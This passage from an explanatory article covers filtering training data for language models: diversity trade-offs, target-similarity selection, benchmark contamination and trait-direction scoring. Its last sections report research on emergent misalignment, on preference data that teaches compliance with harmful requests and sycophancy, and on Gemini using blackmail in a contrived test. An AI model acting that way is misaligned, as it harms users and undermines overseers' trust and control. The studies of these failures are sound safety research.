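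That is a large change, and the gap between the two similarities improved for 98.5% of the triplets. But the altered copy still scored higher more than two-thirds of the time, so picking at random would have done better. The rewrites were also about five times as long as the originals, and the encoder may have learned some cues from length or style. Adeola found no sign that longer rewrites had an advantage over shorter ones, but the test had no altered copies of matching length.

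The new encoder also got worse at other tasks. It penalises missing information, so an accurate summary can score low. The correlation between its similarity scores and experts' ratings of whether summaries were consistent with their sources fell from 0.21 to 0.02. It gave a high score to one summary that named the right footballers but made false claims about them. Both faults would cause problems when filtering instruction data, because a good response often uses only part of the information in its prompt, and a bad one often names the right things.

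Even an encoder that captured every factual difference would need a correct reference to compare answers with. It could separate the 90-day answer from a 30-day one, but choosing which to keep would require the shop's returns policy or an example that someone had checked against it.

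## How much filtering costs in lost diversity

A low score only means that an example is unusual. It may be noise or the only example of its kind. Salmon has the lowest score in the shop's pool, and the shop loses nothing by dropping it. But if one customer asked who pays the import duty on a parcel to Norway, that message could also score low, because nothing else in the pool resembles it.

The same problem appears in pretraining data. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) explains that noise often lies among the outliers, so filters risk discarding valuable minority text, such as technical papers full of rare terms. In tests on Dolma, a mostly English web collection with a little program code, filtering removed the code. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) tested filters that remove harmful text from pretraining data. The filters reduced harmful content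 but also further reduced the representation of groups vulnerable to discrimination.

### A pool of 10,000 examples

To illustrate the trade-off, suppose a pool contains 8,500 common valid examples, 500 rare valid ones and 1,000 noisy ones. One developer drops the 1,500 examples least similar to the rest. Another instead removes 4,000 near-repeats from the original pool, all of them common valid examples.

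| Pool (invented figures) | Common valid | Rare valid | Noisy | Share noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8,500 | 500 | 1,000 | 10% |
| Without the 1,500 least similar | 8,150 | 150 | 200 | 2.4% |
| Without 4,000 near-repeats | 4,500 | 500 | 1,000 | 16.7% |

The first filter removes 80% of the noise and 70% of the rare examples. Dropping 1,500 examples at random would have removed only about 75 rare ones, but noise would have stayed at 10%. The second filter keeps every rare example and raises their share from 5% to 8.3%, but it also keeps every noisy example, so the share of noise rises too. In a real pool, some of the noise would also repeat, so its share would rise less.

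Whether the first filter is worth using depends on how much good a rare example does. Suppose losing 350 common examples does no harm, because thousands of similar ones remain. The filter also removes 800 noisy examples and 350 rare ones, so it helps overall if a rare example does less than 800/350, or about 2.3, times as much good as a noisy one does harm. This is only a rough guide, because the only example about import duty does more good than the tenth one, and the harm from a noisy example varies with the kind of noise.

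The rise in the share of noise may help explain a result from Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned small models on selections from a pool of 90,000 examples. Qwen2.5-1.5B averaged 33.1 on four benchmarks when the only filter was removing semantic duplicates, and 39.4 when trained on a random half of the pool. Yet the same step helped as part of a four-step procedure, whose average fell from 41.6 to 40.9 without it. Wu and colleagues didn't measure the share of noise, and the deduplicated set may have differed in size from the random half, so other explanations are possible.

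### QDIT: quality against coverage

Some methods make the balance between quality and diversity an explicit setting. In QDIT, which Bukharin, Li and colleagues (2024) present in *Data Diversity Matters for Robust Instruction Tuning*, a single number $\alpha$ sets it. The method measures the diversity of a selected set $A$ by how well it covers the whole pool $V$:

$$d(A) = \sum_{v \in V} \max_{a \in A} \text{sim}(a,v)$$

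This is the facility-location function, named after the problem of placing warehouses so that every customer has one nearby. For each example in the pool, it takes the cosine similarity to the closest selected example, then adds up the results. The embeddings cover only the prompts.

QDIT builds the set one example at a time. At each step it adds the candidate $a$ with the highest value of

$$(1-\alpha)\,\big[d(A \cup \{a\}) - d(A)\big] + \alpha\, q(a)$$

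where $q(a)$ is a quality score from a model. With $\alpha = 1$ only quality counts, and with $\alpha = 0$ only coverage does.

Suppose a pool has two password questions, one parcel question and one refund question, and QDIT has already selected the first password question. The second password question has a similarity of 0.9 to the first, so adding it raises coverage by 0.1. The parcel and refund questions each have a similarity of 0.2 to the selected question and 0.4 to each other. Adding the parcel question raises its own highest similarity to a selected question from 0.2 to 1 and the refund question's from 0.2 to 0.4, so coverage rises by 1.0.

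| Candidate | Coverage gain | Quality | Total, $\alpha$ = 0.7 | Total, $\alpha$ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second password question | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| Parcel question | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.72 | 0.64 |

At 0.7 QDIT picks the parcel question, and at 0.9 it picks the better-written repeat.

The coverage term favours neglected groups more than isolated examples. If a candidate raises the best similarity of 200 messages from 0.3 to 0.9, coverage grows by 120. An isolated example raises only its own best similarity, from perhaps 0.3 to 1, so coverage grows by 0.7. This keeps Salmon out for a long time, but it also keeps out the only question about import duty.

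Bukharin and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-1 7B on selections from five instruction datasets, taking 10,000 examples from each of the three large ones and 1,000 or 3,000 from the small ones. Claude 2 compared each model's answers with those of a model trained on all 52,000 Alpaca examples. A winning score of 1 again means as many wins as losses. The table averages the scores over the five datasets.

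| Selection | All prompts | Hardest tenth of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Quality only | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| QDIT | 1.04 | 1.01 |

Selecting for coverage as well as quality, as QDIT does, raised the score by 0.04 across all prompts and by 0.06 on the hardest tenth. On the hardest prompts, however, selecting by quality alone did worse than random selection for two of the five datasets, and QDIT did worse than quality alone for one. The gains were more consistent when a reward model (a model trained to predict which answers people prefer) scored the answers. By that measure, QDIT improved the worst tenth of answers for all five datasets, by 5.2% on average, but it raised the overall mean by only 1.5% and hardly changed the best answers.

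Selecting data for quality alone can lower a model's score on DROP, a standard benchmark that tests reading comprehension with questions that require counting or arithmetic. With data from UltraChat, a large set of generated conversations, the DROP score was 26.2 for random selection, 17.0 for quality alone and 26.7 for QDIT. With Alpaca, the scores were 26.3, 19.6 and 27.0. Quality alone did not cause a similar drop on the other three datasets.

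The best values of $\alpha$ were mostly between 0.5 and 0.9, and results were markedly worse at both 0.1 and 1. Bukharin and colleagues also tried two simpler rules on UltraChat, a greedy one like DEITA's and one that took equal numbers of examples from 100 clusters. Both scored slightly below QDIT on average and often far below it on the hardest prompts. But the greedy rule used a similarity threshold of 0.5, much stricter than DEITA's 0.9, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of removing only close repeats.

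Raising quality doesn't always reduce diversity. *H-MSAE* (2026) compares selections of 50,000 examples, measuring diversity by effective rank, roughly the number of independent directions in which the embeddings vary. Random selection kept a broad range at lower quality, and a competing method raised quality but narrowed the range. The paper's own method, which weights coverage by quality, scored highest on both. A filtered selection can therefore be more diverse than a random one, because random selection reproduces any imbalance in the pool.

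### NovelSum and rival measures of diversity

A developer who wants to preserve diversity needs a way to measure it, and different measures can rank the same datasets in different orders. Yang, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Data Diversity for Instruction Tuning*, propose NovelSum, which adds up how much each example differs from the others in the selected set. With their default settings, the novelty of example $x_i$ is

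$$v(x_i) = \sum_{j \neq i} \frac{1}{r_{ij}}\,\sqrt{\sigma(x_j)}\;d(x_i,x_j), \qquad \sigma(x_j) = \frac{1}{\sum_{k=1}^{10} d(x_j, N_k(x_j))}$$

Here $d$ is the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity), and $r_{ij}$ is 1 for the nearest other example, 2 for the next, and so on, so near neighbours count most. Without this weighting, thousands of large distances to unrelated examples would hide the fact that an example has an exact copy.

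The density $\sigma(x_j)$ is high when $x_j$ lies close to its ten nearest neighbours $N_k(x_j)$ in the full pool. Suppose those ten distances add up to 0.25 in a crowded region and to 4 in a sparse one. Distances are multiplied by the square root of the density, which is 2 in the crowded region and 0.5 in the sparse one, so a distance of 0.1 becomes 0.2 and 0.05 respectively. The reasoning is that mathematics and code fill small, dense regions, where examples with similar embeddings can still teach different things.

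To test the measure, Yang and colleagues built 53 datasets of 10,000 examples each, using several selection methods and sources, and fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on each. They repeated the test with Qwen2.5 7B on 25 datasets. The table shows how well some of the measures correlated with the models' combined scores on MT-Bench and AlpacaEval. Each figure is the mean of the Pearson and Spearman correlation coefficients.

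| Measure | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| NovelSum | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Evenness of spread over clusters | 0.86 | 0.63 |
| Spread within clusters | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| Facility location | 0.77 | 0.08 |
| Sum of all pairwise cosine distances | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Distance to the nearest neighbour | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Share of distinct words | −0.27 | −0.30 |

Some of these correlations come from easy contrasts, because the comparison included datasets with only 100 distinct examples and samples from sources such as Dolly and Alpaca, which may be worse for reasons other than diversity. Ranking five methods that all selected from the same combined pool is a harder test. Based on the averages in the paper, ranking by NovelSum still puts these methods in nearly the right order for Llama and roughly the right order for Qwen. Facility location does badly on Qwen, where its scores are lowest for the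 two methods that worked best.

NovelSum is also sensitive to its settings. For Llama, removing the neighbour weighting lowered the correlation from 0.97 to 0.55, removing the density factor lowered it to 0.91, and doubling the exponent on density from 0.5 to 1 lowered it to 0.76.

The formula doesn't separate novelty from noise, so a garbled transcript far from everything else gets a high score. To avoid this, Yang and colleagues first removed every example shorter than 256 tokens, because short examples were often poor and tended to be outliers. That suited their pool of long conversations, but the same rule would delete every example in the shop's table.

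Llama scored 6.47 on MT-Bench when fine-tuned on 10,000 examples selected with NovelSum, compared with 6.18 for random selection. Without quality scores, QDIT's coverage term gave 6.21 and a rule like DEITA's gave 6.17. NovelSum's advantage over random selection is useful but modest for a measure with a correlation of 0.97. Much of that correlation reflects how poorly very repetitive datasets perform, and a random sample of a large pool is seldom that repetitive.

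Embeddings also capture only one kind of diversity. In *From Macro to Micro*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) had one model rewrite the responses to 117,000 prompts so that their quality would be similar. They then trained Llama 2 7B on sets that ranged from least to most diverse by each of several measures. A score of 50 meant parity with a model trained on 10,000 random examples. Increasing the diversity of the prompts, as measured by embedding clusters, from least to most raised the score by about 1.5 to 2.4 points, depending on the set's size. Increasing the variety of words in the responses raised it by about 5 to 10 points. A developer who checks only the prompts' embeddings could fail to notice that a filter has left the responses sounding alike.

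### When a narrower set does better

Preserving diversity is not always worth the loss in quality. Aynetdinov, Haller and Akbik (2026), in *Repetition over Diversity*, tested this in pretraining with German web text. They trained 350-million-parameter models on 100 billion tokens each, using either one pass through a broad sample or several passes through a smaller, filtered set. The strictest of their own filters kept only documents that three classifiers labeled coherent, informative and educational, about 5% of the 496 million documents.

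| Training text | Unique tokens | Passes | Average on six tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 100 billion | 1 | 34.35 |
| Coherent documents | 100 billion | 1 | 36.48 |
| Chosen by embeddings to resemble benchmarks and instruction data | 35 billion | 2.9 | 37.28 |
| Coherent, informative and educational | 28 billion | 3.6 | 39.24 |
| An earlier filtered set, AA High | 21 billion | 4.8 | 33.14 |

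Training repeatedly on the strictly filtered text beat training on new random text by almost 5 points. The lead was slightly larger for models with a billion parameters, and it persisted when the smaller models trained on 200 billion tokens, or 7.2 passes over the filtered set. It also remained after instruction tuning. When the 350-million-parameter models were fine-tuned on the same 52,000 German examples, those trained on the filtered text answered 14.4% of test prompts correctly, compared with 9.1% for those trained on the random text. Models trained on the set chosen by embeddings scored 9.4%, barely better than random, even though that set was chosen partly for its resemblance to instruction data.

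AA High shows that repetition doesn't make up for a poor filter. Aynetdinov and colleagues blame the weak models that graded its documents, but those documents were also much shorter than the ones in the other sets.

These results don't show that diversity is unimportant. The strictest set still has 24.5 million documents, far more than any fine-tuning pool discussed here, and none of the tests covered rare topics or dialects. The models were also small. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) found that in English pretraining, with enough compute, training on the unfiltered pool worked better than using any of the five filters tested. For the shop, the German study supports a narrower conclusion, that a few thousand sound examples, seen several times, may be better than a larger set full of poor ones.

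### When noise does no harm

Some of what a filter removes may be useful. In *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025) damaged the instructions in a fine-tuning set of 122,806 examples and left the responses unchanged. They deleted, shuffled, replaced or inserted words, removed function words such as "the", or added spelling mistakes. They made versions of the set with 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the instructions damaged, then trained two Qwen and two Llama models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, on each version and on the original.

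Llama 3.1 70B scored 78.1 on MMLU after training on clean instructions and 78.6 after training on the fully damaged set. When the test instructions were all damaged too, the scores were 71.4 and 72.8, respectively. So training on noisy instructions made the model a little more robust to noisy instructions from users, without lowering its score on clean questions.

The gains were small and uneven. When all the test instructions were damaged, Llama 3.1 8B did slightly better on GSM8K after clean training. On the clean version of BBH, it scored 63.0 after training on clean instructions, then 66.0, 62.7, 62.9 and 66.2 as the share of damaged instructions rose. This variation may be due more to chance in training than to the noise.

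Alajrami and colleagues suggest that damaged instructions act as regularisation by stopping the model from relying on fixed phrases. The task is also often clear from the rest of the prompt, which they left intact. Neither explanation would apply to wrong responses, because the model learns to produce those. The shop should therefore keep a badly spelt message if its reply is correct, particularly as real customers will write that way.

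### How to check a filter

A developer can measure most of these losses before relying on a filter. The easiest check is the keep-rate, the share of examples that survive, calculated separately for each task, language and source. In the invented pool, the first filter keeps 85% of all examples, but it keeps 96% of the common valid ones and only 30% of the rare valid ones. The developer doesn't know in advance which examples are rare and valid, but usually knows which are in Norwegian or concern customs. If one group has a much lower keep-rate than the rest, either it is unusually noisy or the filter is removing its examples for being different.

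A developer can find where a filter stops being worthwhile by testing several thresholds. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the developer removes the same 1,500 examples in three steps, starting with the least similar.

| Examples removed | Noisy | Rare valid | Common valid | Noisy per rare example removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 500 | 400 | 80 | 20 | 5.0 |
| Next 500 | 250 | 130 | 120 | 1.9 |
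| Last 500 | 150 | 140 | 210 | 1.1 |

If a rare example helps the model twice as much as a noisy one harms it, the full filter does slightly more good than harm, because it removes 2.3 noisy examples for every rare one. But only the first tightening of the threshold helps. Each later one does more harm than good, which a test of a single threshold would have missed. Because rare examples can't be counted directly in practice, a real sweep has to train a model at several thresholds and report the results for each task separately.

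Each model in the sweep needs to be compared with one trained on a random subset of the same size as its filtered subset. Wu and colleagues tested a filter that prefers instructions containing many verbs with long phrases attached. Models trained on the filtered data averaged 36.3 with a tenth of the pool, 37.4 with three-tenths and 40.5 with half. Training on a random half gave 39.4. The filter therefore beat random selection when both kept half the pool, but comparing the filtered tenth with the random half would make the filter look worse than random selection.

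Comparing filtering with training on the full pool shows whether to filter at all. *Data filtering methods for training language models* (2026) compares filtering with both the full data and random removal on classification datasets, using filters that look for wrong labels rather than low similarity. On one dataset, filtering raised F1 by 0.013 over the full data and by 0.135 over random removal. Random removal therefore lowered F1 by about 0.12, a loss the filter had to offset before it could improve on the full data. On RuCoLA, a set of 8,524 examples, filtering consistently beat random removal but did no better than keeping everything. The filter found real errors there, but the benefit of removing them was about equal to the harm from losing data.

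The last check is to read what the filter dropped. A random sample of 200 from the 1,500 discarded examples would contain about 107 noisy ones, 47 rare ones and 47 common ones, and would estimate the share of noise among the discards to within about 7 percentage points. The developer should also read a sample of what the filter kept, because errors like Jacket appear only there, and sample extra discards from any group with a low keep-rate. If many of the Norwegian discards turn out to be good, the developer can compare Norwegian messages only with each other, or exempt them from the filter and check them by hand.

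## Whether the gains carry over to new tasks and remove unwanted behaviour

A filter that beats a random subset of the same size may still help only on the tasks used to build it. Most tests of target similarity use queries from the same benchmarks as the test questions, so good scores show only that selection works for tasks the developer had in mind. Few studies separately test generalisation, meaning performance on tasks that played no part in training or selection. A model may also keep an unwanted behaviour after the developer removes the examples that display it.

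### Queries from unrelated sources

Ivison and colleagues repeated their RDS+ experiment with queries from outside their seven test tasks. They tried Arena Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests from chatbot users, and WildChat, the collection of ChatGPT conversations. As before, they used RDS+ to select 326,000 examples from the Tülu 2 pool to train Llama 2 7B.

| Source of the queries | Average of seven tasks | GSM8K | AlpacaEval | Average of the other five |
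|---|---|---|---|---|
| The test tasks' own benchmarks | 50.9 | 35.2 | 45.6 | 55.1 |
| Arena Hard | 50.4 | 36.2 | 59.4 | 51.4 |
| WildChat | 47.8 | 24.8 | 39.3 | 54.0 |
| No queries (balanced random selection) | 47.5 | 21.8 | 43.2 | 53.5 |

Selecting data with Arena Hard queries nearly matched task-specific selection on average. Ivison and colleagues conclude that a high-quality query set selects training data that generalises well to unseen tasks. But the whole lead over random selection comes from two tasks, AlpacaEval and GSM8K. AlpacaEval's open-ended requests closely resemble those in Arena Hard. The gain on GSM8K is better evidence of generalisation, though some difficult user requests also involve mathematics. On the other five tasks, Arena Hard queries did worse than no queries.

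The same experiment went much worse on the newer Tülu 3 pool, with Llama 3.1 8B and a larger budget.

| Source of the queries | Average of seven tasks | AlpacaEval | TyDiQA | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The test tasks' own benchmarks | 76.1 | 80.2 | 72.1 | 90.2 |
| No queries (balanced random selection) | 74.7 | 72.4 | 68.8 | 87.4 |
| Arena Hard | 67.3 | 84.5 | 49.4 | 66.3 |

Arena Hard queries again led to the best AlpacaEval score. They also beat random selection on GSM8K but did worse than it on the other five tasks. The gap was largest on TyDiQA and SQuAD, where the right answer is usually a few words from a passage. A model trained mostly on long replies to difficult requests may stop giving short answers.

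Results from the two pools are more alike than their averages suggest. In both, using Arena Hard queries helped on open-ended requests and mathematics but hurt on other tasks, and the harm was much larger on the second pool. The reason for the larger harm is unclear because these are single runs and the pool, model and budget all changed together. Only results from the first pool support the claim that selection generalises to unseen tasks.

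### Matching web pages to benchmarks

A pretraining study tested held-out tasks more thoroughly. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) presents a method called BETR, which selects web pages by their similarity to benchmark questions:

1. Embed the benchmarks' training questions and a sample of 10 million web pages.
2. For each question, rank the pages by cosine similarity.
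3. Score each page by the best rank that any question gives it.
4. Train a small, fast classifier to recognise the top tenth of the sample, and use it to score the whole pool.
5. Keep the highest-scoring pages, up to 10% of the pool's tokens.

The researchers used two groups of benchmarks, one with ten common tests, including MMLU, and one with 39 other tests. They matched pages to each group in turn and trained models with 7 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens. They compared this method with DCLM-Baseline, an existing filter that favours pages resembling instruction data and simple explanations from a web forum.

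| Pages selected by | Average on the 10 common benchmarks | Average on the 39 others |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the 10 common benchmarks | 66.5 | 44.2 |
| Similarity to the 39 others | 65.0 | 46.4 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 64.8 | 46.3 |

Matching pages to the ten common benchmarks gained 1.7 points over DCLM-Baseline on those benchmarks and lost 2.1 on the others. Someone who looked only at the ten would have picked the filter that did worst on everything else. Matching to the 39 was safer, since it also did slightly better than DCLM-Baseline on the ten benchmarks it had not used. (Its 46.4 is not a held-out score, because some of the 39 benchmarks' test questions served as queries. A separate experiment found that using test questions as queries instead of training questions made almost no difference.)

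Matching the training data to fewer benchmarks produced models with narrower abilities. In a smaller experiment, a model trained on pages matched to HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion, scored 61.5 on HellaSwag but only 28.7 on MMLU, where guessing gives 25. Training on pages matched to all ten benchmarks gave 59.9 on HellaSwag and 48.9 on MMLU. On held-out tasks, going from one target benchmark to five brought no improvement, but scores rose steadily as the researchers added more. A developer who can't foresee every use of a model should therefore collect queries from many kinds of task, rather than more queries of one kind.

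The best strictness depended on the size of the training run. The researchers kept the top 3%, 10%, 30% or 100% of tokens and fitted a curve to the best choice at each amount of compute, with larger models for larger amounts:

$$F = 4 \times 10^{-5} \times C^{0.25}$$

Here $F$ is the percentage of tokens to keep and $C$ is the number of arithmetic operations in training. Sixteen times as much compute doubles $F$. Of the percentages tested, 3% was best at $10^{20}$ operations, 10% at around $10^{22}$ and 30% at $10^{23}$. When the researchers kept the model's size fixed and trained it for longer, the best percentage rose much more slowly. A strict filter that works in a small trial may therefore be too strict for a larger model.

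These results come from English web pages, and the researchers didn't test whether the gains remain after fine-tuning. A fine-tuning pool is far smaller than the web, so the formula doesn't give a usable percentage for it. The trade-off between targeted and held-out tasks is more likely to carry over, because Ivison and colleagues found a similar trade-off with Arena Hard.

### Reworded test questions

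Even a real gain on new questions from a benchmark can overstate how much a model has learned. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) studied training data that contains reworded test questions. They searched the fine-tuning data and 1% of the pretraining data of Olmo 3, an open model. All of the roughly 420 problems they used from the programming benchmark MBPP had at least one semantic duplicate in the data they searched, as did 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming contest site. The usual methods for removing test questions from training data missed most of these duplicates, and the best single method caught 6.5%.

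To measure the effect, the researchers split each benchmark in half, fine-tuned Olmo 3 on copies or reworded versions of one half, and tested it on both halves. They also fine-tuned it on the non-duplicate examples from Olmo's own data with the highest cosine similarity to the benchmark. The table shows accuracy on MuSR, a set of reasoning problems told as stories.

| Fine-tuning data | Questions with a copy in training | Other MuSR questions |
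|---|---|---|
| None | not applicable | 66.0 |
| Exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 |
| Reworded versions (three kinds) | 85.7 to 87.5 | 86.0 to 87.9 |
| Most similar examples by cosine | not applicable | 65.3 to 68.6 |

Training Olmo 3 on reworded MuSR questions raised its accuracy on that benchmark by about 20 points, and by just as much on the half that had no duplicates in the training data. Training on the examples with the highest cosine similarity barely changed accuracy. After training on the reworded questions, scores on a related benchmark of detective stories stayed about the same, which suggests that the model had learned to handle MuSR questions rather than to reason better. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalisation. The detective benchmark is weak evidence, however, because Olmo 3 scores close to chance on it. Part of the gain on MuSR may also come from the worked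 solutions that a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, wrote for the duplicates.

Much smaller amounts of duplication also raised scores. In another experiment, 500 of the 10,000 training examples were reworded versions of half the MuSR questions, with four versions of each question. After ten passes over the training data, three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other half than the same models trained without duplicates.

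Results on the other benchmarks were more mixed. Training on reworded MBPP problems raised accuracy on problems without duplicates from 46.4 to 53.6. The gain extended beyond MBPP, as the score on HumanEval, a separate programming benchmark, rose from 55.3 to 67.0. Training on reworded ZebraLogic puzzles, in which the solver works out who owns what from a list of clues, barely helped and sometimes lowered performance.

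A filter whose queries come from a benchmark looks for examples that resemble it. If a pool of millions contains reworded test questions, the filter will tend to find them, which could inflate the gains from target similarity. Ivison and colleagues used some HumanEval questions as queries and tested on the rest, but this doesn't solve the problem, because training on reworded test questions also improves scores on questions that have no duplicate. They also removed exact repeats from the pool, which leaves the reworded questions in place. Nobody knows how much of RDS+'s lead on GSM8K comes from such questions. Testing on a second school mathematics benchmark that supplied no queries would help to separate better mathematics from familiarity with GSM8K.

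The MuSR experiment shows that the nearest examples in a pool can still be useless. Olmo's data had nothing like MuSR in it, and the highest cosine similarity was only about 0.4, so the table doesn't rule out cosine similarity as a way to find useful data. On ZebraLogic, the nearest examples were mostly much easier puzzles, and training on them lowered accuracy from 36.9 to 22.9. A developer should look at the top matches before training on them.

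Shallow generalisation may be enough for the shop. Its assistant only has to answer the shop's own customers, so it does its job if it handles rewordings of their usual questions well. The shop should still test the assistant on messages received after the training data was chosen, and separately on any new product or policy.

### Scoring data along a trait direction

A developer may also want to filter out behaviour, such as flattery or malice, that can appear in answers on any topic. Text embeddings are poorly suited to this because they mostly reflect topic and wording. In 2025, Chen, Arditi and colleagues, in work with Anthropic, introduced persona vectors, which use a model's hidden states instead. They average the hidden states at one layer over responses that show a trait, then subtract the average over responses that don't. Topics common to both groups mostly cancel out, which leaves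 a direction $v$ for the trait.

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, describe how to score training data with it. For a prompt $x$ with training response $y$, let $y'$ be the response that the model would give before training, and let $a$ stand for the hidden state. The score is

$$v \cdot \big[a(x,y) - a(x,y')\big]$$

Multiplying by $v$ is a projection, which measures how far a hidden state lies along the trait direction. The score is high if the training response shows more of the trait than the model's own response. The vector filter, a version that needs less compute, leaves out $y'$ and uses only $v \cdot a(x,y)$.

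Suppose $v$ = (0.6, 0.8). One example has hidden states of (5,5) for the training response and (5,0) for the model's own response. Their projections are 7 and 3, so the score is 4. A second example has hidden states of (10,1) and (10,0), with projections of 6.8 and 6, so its score is 0.8. The vector filter rates the two examples almost equally, at 7 and 6.8, although training on the second would add little to the trait the model already shows.

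According to Kowal and colleagues, Chen's team showed that this score can identify, before training, data that will give a model a trait. Kowal and colleagues tested how far this holds on four datasets known to cause emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow bad examples makes a model behave badly in general. The datasets contained extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and wrong solutions to school mathematics problems, each mixed with an equal number of harmless examples. The researchers scored every example, dropped the highest-scoring ones, fine-tuned a model on the rest, and had a language model rate how "evil" the fine-tuned model's answers were.

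The projection scores worked well for opinions and medical advice, where the bad examples resembled the answers in the test. On these, they did better than influence functions, a much slower method that uses gradients to estimate how each example changes the model's behaviour. On the mathematics mistakes, the vector filter sometimes failed completely, and the full score was less reliable than influence functions. Combining the trait direction with gradients gave the best results. The score therefore predicts behaviour best when the training data openly displays the trait, and much worse when training on wrong sums makes the model malicious in other tasks.

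The vector filter's main advantage is speed. It scored 1,000 examples in 57 seconds, compared with 142 seconds for the full score and about 1,160 seconds for influence functions, not counting some extra preparation that influence functions need.

The vector filter also did well on real data. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2 7B on the English part of OASST1, a collection of conversations written by volunteers, of which 2% to 3% is toxic. Training on all of it raised the model's score for following instructions from 38 to 67, and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on only the 5% that the vector filter rated safest raised the instruction score to 67 as well, with an evil score of 0.8. However, evil scores were very low throughout, and part of the reduction may come from training on less data.

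This kind of filter will miss any fault that the developer didn't think to create a direction for in advance. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) uses directions for eight unpleasant traits to compare two ways of writing training text that teaches a model a false fact. Each direction perfectly separated new examples of its trait, but only the one for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) distinguished the two kinds of text for all seven facts tested. The paper treats even that result as an unclear sign of misalignment.

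### Predicting what preference data will teach

One way around that limit is to look for thousands of concepts at once. In June 2026 the interpretability company Goodfire released a method called predictive data debugging. It applies to preference data, in which each prompt has a chosen and a rejected response, and training makes the chosen one more probable relative to the rejected one. *Predictive Data Debugging* argues that an embedding combines every aspect of a text into one vector, while the model's own concepts can be examined separately. Goodfire is building the method into a product, so it has a commercial interest in that argument.

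In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) use a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits hidden states into many features, each of which tends to respond to a recognisable concept. They run both responses of every pair through the model, group features that occur together, and measure which groups are more active in the chosen responses than in the rejected ones. Training should strengthen the concepts those groups represent.

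The method's predictions were tested on Dolci, an open set of about 260,000 pairs, by training Llama 3.1 8B on it and comparing the features in the model's responses before and after. For concepts that occur across the whole dataset, the predictions had an $R^2$ of 0.9, where 1 would mean they explained all the variation in how much each group of features changed. For concepts tied to particular prompts, $R^2$ was 0.58. Many of these prompt groups made up only about 0.1% of the data. The test prompts also came from Dolci, so the 0.9 measures how well the method predicts behaviour on familiar prompts rather than new ones.

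The method found problems that few people would have looked for. Some chosen responses complied with harmful requests presented as fiction, and training on the data made models comply with more harmful requests. Other groups of pairs rewarded invented web links on sensitive subjects, praise for nonsensical theories of physics, and stories in which fish die from the smell of people passing gas in a pond.

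Unwanted behaviour was harder to remove than to detect. Bhalla and colleagues tried to stop the model from learning unwanted formatting, such as bold text and emoji, by leaving the relevant tokens out of training. This brought the formatting close to its earlier level with little loss of accuracy, although targeting one kind of formatting also reduced the others. Filtering was less reliable against broad traits such as overconfidence. For harmful requests, the method that worked most consistently across four models was to keep all the data and subtract a concept's score from the training reward. Changing the reward can push a model away from a behaviour, whereas filtering can only stop the model from learning it.

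Four behaviours tied to particular prompts were the hardest to fix. Even with the best method for each, only invented links fell by a statistically significant amount. The researchers removed examples of one kind of fan fiction by searching for telltale text patterns, but training still made it more common. They later found a larger group of similar stories in data from an earlier training stage, and suggest that ordinary fiction in the remaining pairs may have strengthened what the model had already learned.

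### Traits that survive filtering

Google DeepMind had more evidence of this problem with its Gemini models. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties* reports that most of Gemini's safety-related behaviour seems to come from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, the kind of training on prompts and responses discussed throughout, rather than from later reinforcement learning. Dropping bad responses from the fine-tuning data was therefore an obvious remedy, but it worked surprisingly poorly. In June 2026, Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* set out seven possible reasons:

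- **Mild examples.** The filter misses weak versions of a trait, and the model generalises from them to stronger ones.
- **Subliminal learning.** A trait passes from one model to another through data that has nothing to do with it.
- **A persona from pretraining.** Some fine-tuning data identifies the assistant as Gemini, which brings out whatever the model learned about Gemini in pretraining.
- **A persona from fine-tuning.** The remaining responses still fit best with the kind of assistant that has the trait.
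- **Missing guidance.** The fine-tuning prompts don't cover the test situation, so behaviour from pretraining takes over.
- **Bad prompts.** Some prompts cause strange behaviour even when the responses to them are perfect.
- **Pretraining alone.** The trait would appear whatever the fine-tuning data contained.

The team studied three traits. Gemini expressed distress when users repeatedly told it that it was wrong, doubted that the year was 2026, and used blackmail in a contrived test. To find the causes, the researchers trained the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from Olmo's fine-tuning data and varied only which model wrote the responses.

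The blackmail and the confusion about dates persisted when the responses came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but largely disappeared with Olmo's original responses or responses from two other companies' models. Neither pretraining alone nor the prompts can therefore be the main cause of those two traits. The distress, however, fell with the new prompts regardless of which model wrote the responses.

The researchers then looked for the responses that caused each trait. They focused on the 734 prompts where a response mentioned a date for the confusion about dates, and the 540 where a response involved role-play for blackmail. Using Gemini's responses for these prompts and Olmo's for the rest was enough to cause the trait, and using Olmo's for these prompts and Gemini's for the rest removed it. But when the researchers used only Gemini's responses and dropped these prompts, the trait hardly changed.

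Finding the right examples and dropping them was therefore not enough, because the model still generalised from Gemini's other responses. Replacing the responses instead gave the model examples of a different way to behave. Persona effects and mild examples could both explain this, and the experiments don't show which one does. Subliminal learning is less likely, because it is known to work between models that start from the same parameters, and the two Gemini models did not.

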